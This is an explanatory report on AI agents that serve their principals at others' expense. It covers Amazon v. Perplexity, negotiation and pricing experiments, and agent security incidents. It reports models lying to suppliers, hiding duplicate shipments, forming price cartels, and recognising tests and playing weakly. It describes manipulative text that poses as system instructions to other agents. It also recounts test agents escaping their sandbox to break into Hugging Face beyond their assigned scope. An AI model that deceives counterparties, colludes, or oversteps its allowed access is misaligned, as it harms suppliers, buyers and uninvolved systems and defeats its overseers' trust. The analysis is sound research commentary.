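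The California Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as harm in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff, who spent working time reading and deleting them. The court held, four to three, that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Under this approach, a site can incur real expenses and still have no trespass claim. The user in the example who costs a site $4 doesn't slow its servers. The load would count only if there were a great many such users, or if a judge were willing to anticipate them, as in *eBay*.

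Websites have also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. *hiQ v. LinkedIn* limited its use against scrapers. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that this probably did not violate the CFAA, because anyone can view a public page without permission. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

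### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that shops from inside a user's account presents a different problem, because the pages are private but the user is allowed to see them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can browse and buy on Amazon this way. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and that its activity was indistinguishable from a person's.

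On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued a few days later. Its complaint called the conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*), but Amazon brought its claims under the CFAA and its California counterpart.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity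 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

A panel of the Ninth Circuit then vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. According to SCC Online (2026), the judges relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. They decided that the user had entered Amazon's system. The assistant, in their words, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

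*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into offenders. The panel expressly declined to create a general legal regime for agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

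Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later, with no injunction in force, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a popup message that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

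### When the user agrees and the site refuses

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, Stockopedia reports. The Ninth Circuit had used a similar analogy in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let the borrower in, and the court found that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA.

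Chesney reasoned along the same lines in March. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she considered Amazon's refusal decisive regardless of what its customers had permitted. The appeal judges treated the user as the one accessing the site, so they did not have to weigh the user's permission against Amazon's refusal, and they did not say she was wrong to put the refusal first. They also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

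A user's permission probably protects the supplier of a tool like Comet from the CFAA, at least on the facts before the panel, but it leaves open whether a user who has agreed to terms that forbid agents is liable. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks in his comments how the ruling affects users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. He also expects courts to examine more closely what suppliers do to help. In a 2007 case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a company supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands it, relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against the supplier on several legal theories. Courts might likewise treat an agent that runs mostly on its supplier's servers differently from one that runs in the user's browser.

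Moving responsibility to the user should make the principal's risk account more complete, but it may add little to it. The CFAA generally allows private claims over financial loss only if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. A single user who costs a site $64 in server time is far below that threshold, even if 1,000 others do the same. Contract law has no such threshold, but it would be unusual for a shop to sue its own customers over such small sums. Blocking the agent or closing the account is cheaper, so the principal's main risk is losing the service.

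### Reasons to distrust a site's refusal

Websites have reasons unrelated to harm for excluding agents. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and sponsored listings are of little use to an agent looking for the cheapest suitable pump. Perplexity has accused Amazon of stifling competition. Amazon's suit alleged, among other things, that Perplexity's Comet degraded the shopping experience, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

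Wikimedia gives its content away and complains about the cost of delivering it, whereas some of Amazon's objections to Muse concern how people shop. Amazon objects, for example, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show customers products chosen without regard to their shopping history. A customer who minds this can stop using the agent.

Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and limit a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Civil liberties and open-technology groups had supported Perplexity's appeal. Among them, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and Mozilla and EleutherAI joined the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier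 Foundation* (2026). The Knight Institute said it had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws.

If a platform's refusal were enough to make automated access unlawful, the effects would reach well beyond shopping. Researchers and journalists use automated tools to find out what prices, adverts or search results a platform shows to different people, and the platform could choose which of them may study it. It could also block price comparison services. When eBay won a court order against Bidder's Edge, its servers may have needed protection, but the order also shielded eBay from a service that helped buyers look elsewhere.

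Amazon's case is stronger on other points. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords and that anything users share goes into secure storage. Amazon's spokesperson also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, considers it still unsettled how payments between platforms and agents will work.

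Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems reasonable even if one doubts its motives. A site that cannot tell agents from people cannot measure what agents cost it, and it cannot charge them or slow them down without affecting everyone else. But identification also makes it easier to exclude a competitor, so agent companies have some reason to resist it unless they are guaranteed access in return.

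### The delegation rights model

Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes roughly this exchange. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use the account for them. The user must be able to revoke the delegation. The agent must act as the user's representative, not as a new account holder, and may do only what the user could already do. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it gives no claim to new data or functions.

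The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first makes investments that are worth much less without the others, such as adapting an agent to one shop's pages. They then bargain over the surplus and divide it by Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. The model also includes a safety externality, which represents costs of automated use that the agent provider does not fully bear. These costs include congestion, lost privacy and security failures, and they may fall on the platform, its other users, counterparties or the wider network.

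Zhang and Xu compare three ways of assigning control over agents' access to platforms. Under platform control, the platform can block any agent. Under user control, the user may delegate to an agent without the platform's consent. Under certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards on matters such as authorization, rate limits and data use, but can refuse the rest.

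An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how control affects investment. Suppose an agent creates $24 of value if the user, the provider and the platform all cooperate. If the platform has a veto, each party's Shapley share is $8. If the user and the provider could obtain $18 without the platform, their shares rise to $11 each and the platform's falls to $2. The provider must spend $9 on the agent before bargaining starts. The agent also imposes $8 of losses on other people, which the provider could reduce to $2 by taking a $1 precaution.

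| Control | What the provider does | Provider's profit | Total after others' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Builds nothing | $0 | $0 |
| User | Builds the agent without the precaution | $2 | $7 |
| Certified | Builds the agent with the precaution | $1 | $12 |

With a platform veto, the provider would spend $9 to get $8, so it doesn't build the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem. User control solves it, but the provider then saves $1 by skipping the precaution, and someone else bears the extra $6. Certification makes the precaution a condition of access, and the provider still makes a profit. Certification also does better in Zhang and Xu's own simulations, which use parameter values they describe as illustrative and not as estimates for any real dispute.

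Platform control can still be the better of the two simpler arrangements. If no precaution existed and the losses to others exceeded $15, user control would make the total negative. Zhang and Xu expect the balance to depend on the service. They use Amazon and Perplexity as an example of shopping agents, which mostly save people time, and contrast this with a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent inside a messaging account reads messages from the user's friends, who never authorized it.

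Certification would depend heavily on who writes the standard. A platform that wrote its own could make the requirements so strict that it kept its veto in practice, while agent companies would have a reason to leave out harms to third parties. The proposal also offers little to Wikimedia. Zhang and Xu say that a delegation right does not include a general right to scrape. Most people also read Wikipedia without an account, so a crawler there has no account holder's permission to certify. The crawler's operator can already send as many requests as the servers will answer, and has a reason to avoid any scheme that would make the crawler easier to recognise.

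## Negotiation and pricing agents

A shop that admits agents can still lose money to them by agreeing to a lower price. The buyer's agent may get that price by bargaining well or by lying. A seller's agent can coordinate with rival sellers to raise the price for every buyer. In each case the agent may be doing exactly what its principal wants, but the losses differ in size, and the law permits some of them.

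### A better price

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle would accept anything above $50 and a buyer would pay up to $100. They are about to settle on $80 when the buyer's agent talks the price down to $70. This moves $10 from the seller to the buyer, but the sale still creates $50 of value, the difference between what the bicycle is worth to each of them. The seller also had no right to the extra $10.

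Hard bargaining destroys value when it ends without a sale. Suppose the agent insists on $70 from the start, and one seller in ten walks away. The buyer's expected gain is 0.9 × $30, or $27, compared with $20 from paying $80. The seller's expected gain falls from $30 to 0.9 × $20, or $18. The seller loses $12 and the buyer gains $7, so their combined expected gain falls by $5. A faithful agent would still insist on $70, because that raises its principal's expected gain.

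Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives an idea of how much money can shift to the side with the better agent. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus runs was binding, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

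For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

Opus sellers also received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, presumably because the pairs traded different goods. The $2.45 estimate is safer to use, though Anthropic warns that it may also be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

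Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. A sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened normally benefits both sides, so some of the extra deals may have created new value. Some may equally have come at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same things.

The people with weaker agents mostly failed to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices after controlling for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and both models are now old. A company negotiating with strangers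 would have more reason to press its advantage.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that different language models got significantly different results for their users in simulated sales of consumer products. Some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. The user's own skill may matter too. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did, which Anthropic acknowledges is in some tension with its own finding on instructions.

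If richer people can pay for better models, many small transfers will move money from poorer users to richer ones. The total in dollars stays the same, but anyone who gives priority to the worst-off will consider the result worse. Neither user's risk account would record the loss as harm, and the person who lost might rate the deal as fair.

### People who program fairer offers

Delegating to an agent can make people bargain more fairly. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared people who bargained directly with people who programmed an agent to do it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People made fairer offers through an agent in this game, and also in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their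 share even if the other player refuses. Fear of rejection therefore can't be the whole explanation.

De Melo and colleagues think that programming an agent makes people consider the other side's position and rely on norms of fairness. They found that people also became fairer when they had to decide their moves in advance without an agent, which supports this explanation. But people who used agents were less willing to accept unfair offers, and in the ultimatum game a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

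These participants chose what their agents would offer. The effect may not carry over to someone who tells a language model to get the best price it can, because that person never has to think about a particular offer. Experiments on dishonest instructions are less reassuring. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

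### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, along with amenities such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents and paid for one of the proposals it received. The customer's utility was

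U = V × F − P

Here V is the value of having the need met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase included everything the customer required and 0 if it didn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants a dish with an average price of $11 therefore values it at $22 and is $11 better off after paying that price.

The main measure of success was the sum of the customers' utilities. If a restaurant's agent sells a dish for $9 instead of $11, this measure rises by $2, although the restaurant receives $2 less. A high score shows that agents served customers well, but not how much of the gain came from better matches and how much from businesses' margins.

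The best agents came close to the highest possible score when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. When agents did their own searching, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

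A restaurant with a better offer but a slower agent therefore lost the sale, and the customer missed out on the better meal. This is an accident in Gooen's sense, and more capable agents should cause fewer of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Bansal and colleagues also wrote manipulative descriptions for some of the restaurants. These included invented awards and reviews, warnings of food poisoning at nearby competitors, and text disguised as system instructions that told customers' agents to avoid named rivals. A restaurant's agent that spread such a warning would serve its owner at the expense of both the customer and the rival, which takes no part in the conversation.

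### Lies to suppliers

The researchers wrote those false claims themselves, but agents also invent their own. Some of the clearest examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a year in simulation. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. The agent is told that its goal is to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

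An agent that tells a profitable lie is serving its owner faithfully, as those instructions are worded. Some real owners would approve of every such lie if they knew about it, but most would not.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

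Suppose the competitor would otherwise have quoted $1.20. The lie then moved 20 cents a can from the supplier to the vending business. Honest bargaining might have done the same, but here the supplier accepted the lower price because of a false belief. Suppliers who learn that buyers invent quotes may demand proof or ignore quotes altogether. Checking quotes takes time and money, and if suppliers ignore them, buyers with genuine offers lose a way to get a better price.

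Some of the conduct went beyond negotiation. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Customers fared badly too. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid just $8.54 in refunds across six games.

GPT-6 Astra made the most money, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and Opus 5.5 made $9,235, and both lied. The models differ in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't show whether lying raised or lowered their earnings.

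Newer models haven't been consistently more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in several earlier Claude models, but it negotiated poorly and sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a return to deceptive negotiation.

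The most recent result is hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and had read the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected that the suppliers were fake, placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Earlier models also sometimes reasoned that nobody in the simulation was real. An agent that believes this may treat real suppliers better than its results suggest, or just as badly if it mistakes them for part of a test.

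### Higher prices through coordination

Sellers who coordinate take money from their buyers and prevent some worthwhile sales. Suppose several sellers can each supply a product for $10 a unit. Competition keeps the price at $10, and together they sell 100 units. They then agree to charge $12, and sales fall to 80.

The remaining buyers pay $2 more for each of 80 units, so $160 moves from them to the sellers. The 20 lost sales would have gone to people who valued the product at between $10 and $12. If demand is linear, those values are spread evenly and average $11, which is $1 more than the product costs to supply. The lost sales therefore eliminate 20 × $1, or $20, of value. The people who lose this $20 have no receipt to document it because they didn't buy. In total, buyers lose $180 and sellers gain $160.

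In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' test, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often, but in one run it agreed to coordinate and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

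Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs reports that in one arena run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. According to Andon Labs, the next version, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but continued to lie to suppliers. Training that stops a model from colluding evidently does not necessarily stop it from lying.

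Some of these cartels were fragile. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game in which the agents bought drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price. Sol then complained to the simulated management that Opus had broken the agreement.

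Each owner gains if their own agent cheats on the cartel, so an agent's loyalty to its owner can protect buyers from an agreement between several owners. Here it protected them little, because after both agents had cheated, a drink sold for one cent less than the cartel price, still 64 cents above its wholesale cost.

### High prices without an agreement

The arena agents negotiated their cartels by email. Pricing software can also reach high prices without exchanging any messages, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error and long predates language models. Each seller's algorithm keeps a table of how much profit it expects from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it updates the relevant entry:

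Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

The situation s is the previous round's prices, p is the price the algorithm has just charged, and π is the resulting profit. The last term is the algorithm's estimate of the highest profit available from the new situation, s′. The number α determines how quickly new results replace old estimates, and δ is the weight given to future profit. The formula contains nothing about cooperating with a competitor.

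The incentive to keep prices high comes from how the competitor reacts. Suppose two sellers from the earlier example both charge $12 and sell 40 units each, for a profit of $80 a round. If one charges a cent less, it gets nearly all 80 sales and makes almost $160 in that round. But if the other then drops its price to $10 for two rounds, neither makes any profit in those rounds. The seller that undercut makes less than $160 over the three rounds, when it would have made $240 by keeping its price at $12. After enough of these price wars, an algorithm learns to avoid starting them.

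Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. In the main experiments with two sellers, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the algorithms typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which for a business that changed its prices daily would mean several centuries of experiments and losses. The simulated market was also much more stable than most real ones.

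Language models don't need that training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and keep notes but could not talk to each other, and they still settled on prices above the competitive level. The instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. In their written reasoning, the agents described price wars as a risk.

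A user could therefore give an innocent instruction and unknowingly get a collusive price. Even an owner who read the agent's notes might see only a sensible reluctance to start a price war.

There is less evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. They had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only once all of them had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since greater efficiency alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too.

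### RealPage

The best-known legal case on pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends to landlords what to charge for each apartment. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. The software did what its customers paid for and tenants bore the cost, though it wasn't a language-model agent.

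The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that algorithmic rent pricing cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. The estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been under competition. Pricing software also has legitimate uses. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) found that it helped landlords respond to the market by raising rents in booms and lowering them in downturns. The paper also found that where more landlords used such software, rents rose even for bystanders, the tenants in buildings whose landlords did not use it.

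RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and it could train its models only on lease data at least 12 months old. RealPage would also accept a court-appointed monitor and change features that had limited rent decreases. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Tenants got money from a separate class action, in which Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million.

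The settlement restricts how landlords' information reaches the software. It doesn't forbid landlords from using software that raises rents, so an agent that used only public listings could still raise rents.

### What competition and fraud law forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if the price is reasonable, and it can be a crime. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised this risk and later proposed price floors anyway. Emails like those in the arena would be strong evidence of an agreement if real businesses' agents sent them.

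The Q-learning sellers would probably escape liability. A business may charge a high price, watch its competitors and raise its price when they do, provided it decides alone. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". If two sellers raised the price from $10 to $12 in this way, buyers would lose the same $180 as under a cartel but would usually have no claim.

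Using the same software as a competitor isn't enough to establish an agreement either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The claim before the court didn't depend on the hotels sharing confidential information through the software, which had been central to the RealPage case. Some lawmakers have since tried to narrow this gap. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that bases its recommendations on combined data from several landlords.

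To prove fraud, a victim generally has to show that the other side knowingly or recklessly misstated an important fact to influence the deal, and that the victim reasonably relied on the misstatement and lost money. An invented competing offer can qualify. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else was offering a higher rent. Opus 5.5's fictitious $1.00 soda price is quite similar, although a court might ask whether an experienced supplier should have believed it.

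American law is more lenient when negotiators lie about their own limits, because it tends to treat such claims as part of bargaining. A buyer willing to pay $100 for the bicycle usually does not commit fraud by saying that $70 is the most they will pay. The buyer can usually also keep quiet about being in a hurry to buy.

Neither body of law requires the two sides to have equally good agents. The Anthropic employee's bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. If the $38 sale had been real, the employee would have had no claim against the buyer, because nobody had lied about the bike or fixed its price.

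## Security tools that affect uninvolved systems

A company can test its security by having someone try to break in and report back. AI agents can now do this work, and a faithful one keeps looking until it finds a way in. The company gets the findings, but the agent may pass through other people's systems, or open records about them, before it has anything to report.

### Shared suppliers, hosts and data

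Few companies wrote all the software they depend on. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* notes that most software supply chains are mostly open source, and that most open-source projects make no commitment to a high level of security. Companies also buy business software from outside vendors, rent space on cloud platforms shared with many other customers, and hold records about people who have no say in how those records are protected.

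A break-in can spread along any of these connections. In April 2026, Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, disclosed that intruders had reached its internal systems through Context.ai, a tool that a Vercel employee used. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that hackers then offered for sale what they said were Vercel customers' credentials. A well-meaning tester who took the same route might have come across the same credentials.

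Flaws in popular components also spread to the systems that use them. Researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, but not yet for many of those it had disclosed privately. Anyone else who discovered an unfixed flaw could use it against every company running the affected software.

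Defending a system can also expose others. A published fix gives attackers a good idea of what is wrong with every unpatched copy. A company that sends its logs to an outside analyst also sends any passwords and customer details in them.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

On 26 October 2026, the startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of Elon Musk's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. It sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers probe its systems and report what they find.

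The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Some of the exposed information concerned outsiders. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records. Anthropic says the agents never reached its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

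Cathedral wanted a way in and got one, and neither company has suggested that the agents disobeyed it. As far as outsiders can tell, the agents served Cathedral faithfully, even though they exposed details of Anthropic's customers.

The companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the programme's rules. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully comply with them, did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research, and notified the vendors whose software it had exploited. Public accounts don't specify which rule Cathedral is supposed to have broken, so it is hard to judge which company is right. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic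 was about three weeks from the stock market debut that Matthews mentions.

According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If that is true, the 12 hours may cover only the part that worked. The search would also have moved from systems whose owner had invited researchers to products whose makers may not have invited them.

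The customers lost some privacy, but their actual losses were probably small, and their supplier became somewhat safer. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and kept the affected software switched off until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

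### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known flaws in programs assigned to them. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test.

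On the way, the agents used an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code there, and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*). The customer had nothing to do with OpenAI's test, but the agents used its application to attack someone else. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also listed four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the incident.

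Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The investigators switched to an openly available model on the company's own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the activity to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

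OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had compromised the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April, according to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. The Deep View reports that none of the three had noticed. They learned of it from Anthropic.

### Serving the test and serving the company

OpenAI's agents were trying hard to do well on a test OpenAI had set. Whether this makes them faithful depends on how one interprets OpenAI's request.

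The agents were assigned to exploit particular programs, and Hugging Face was not one of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. The agents therefore violated the instruction as worded, and they also acted against OpenAI's interests. OpenAI wanted to learn how capable its models were, and a score obtained by cheating would have misled it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not raise the score, because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The company then paused some training and moved staff to security work, at what it calls significant cost to its research. It would plainly have refused permission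 if the agents had asked.

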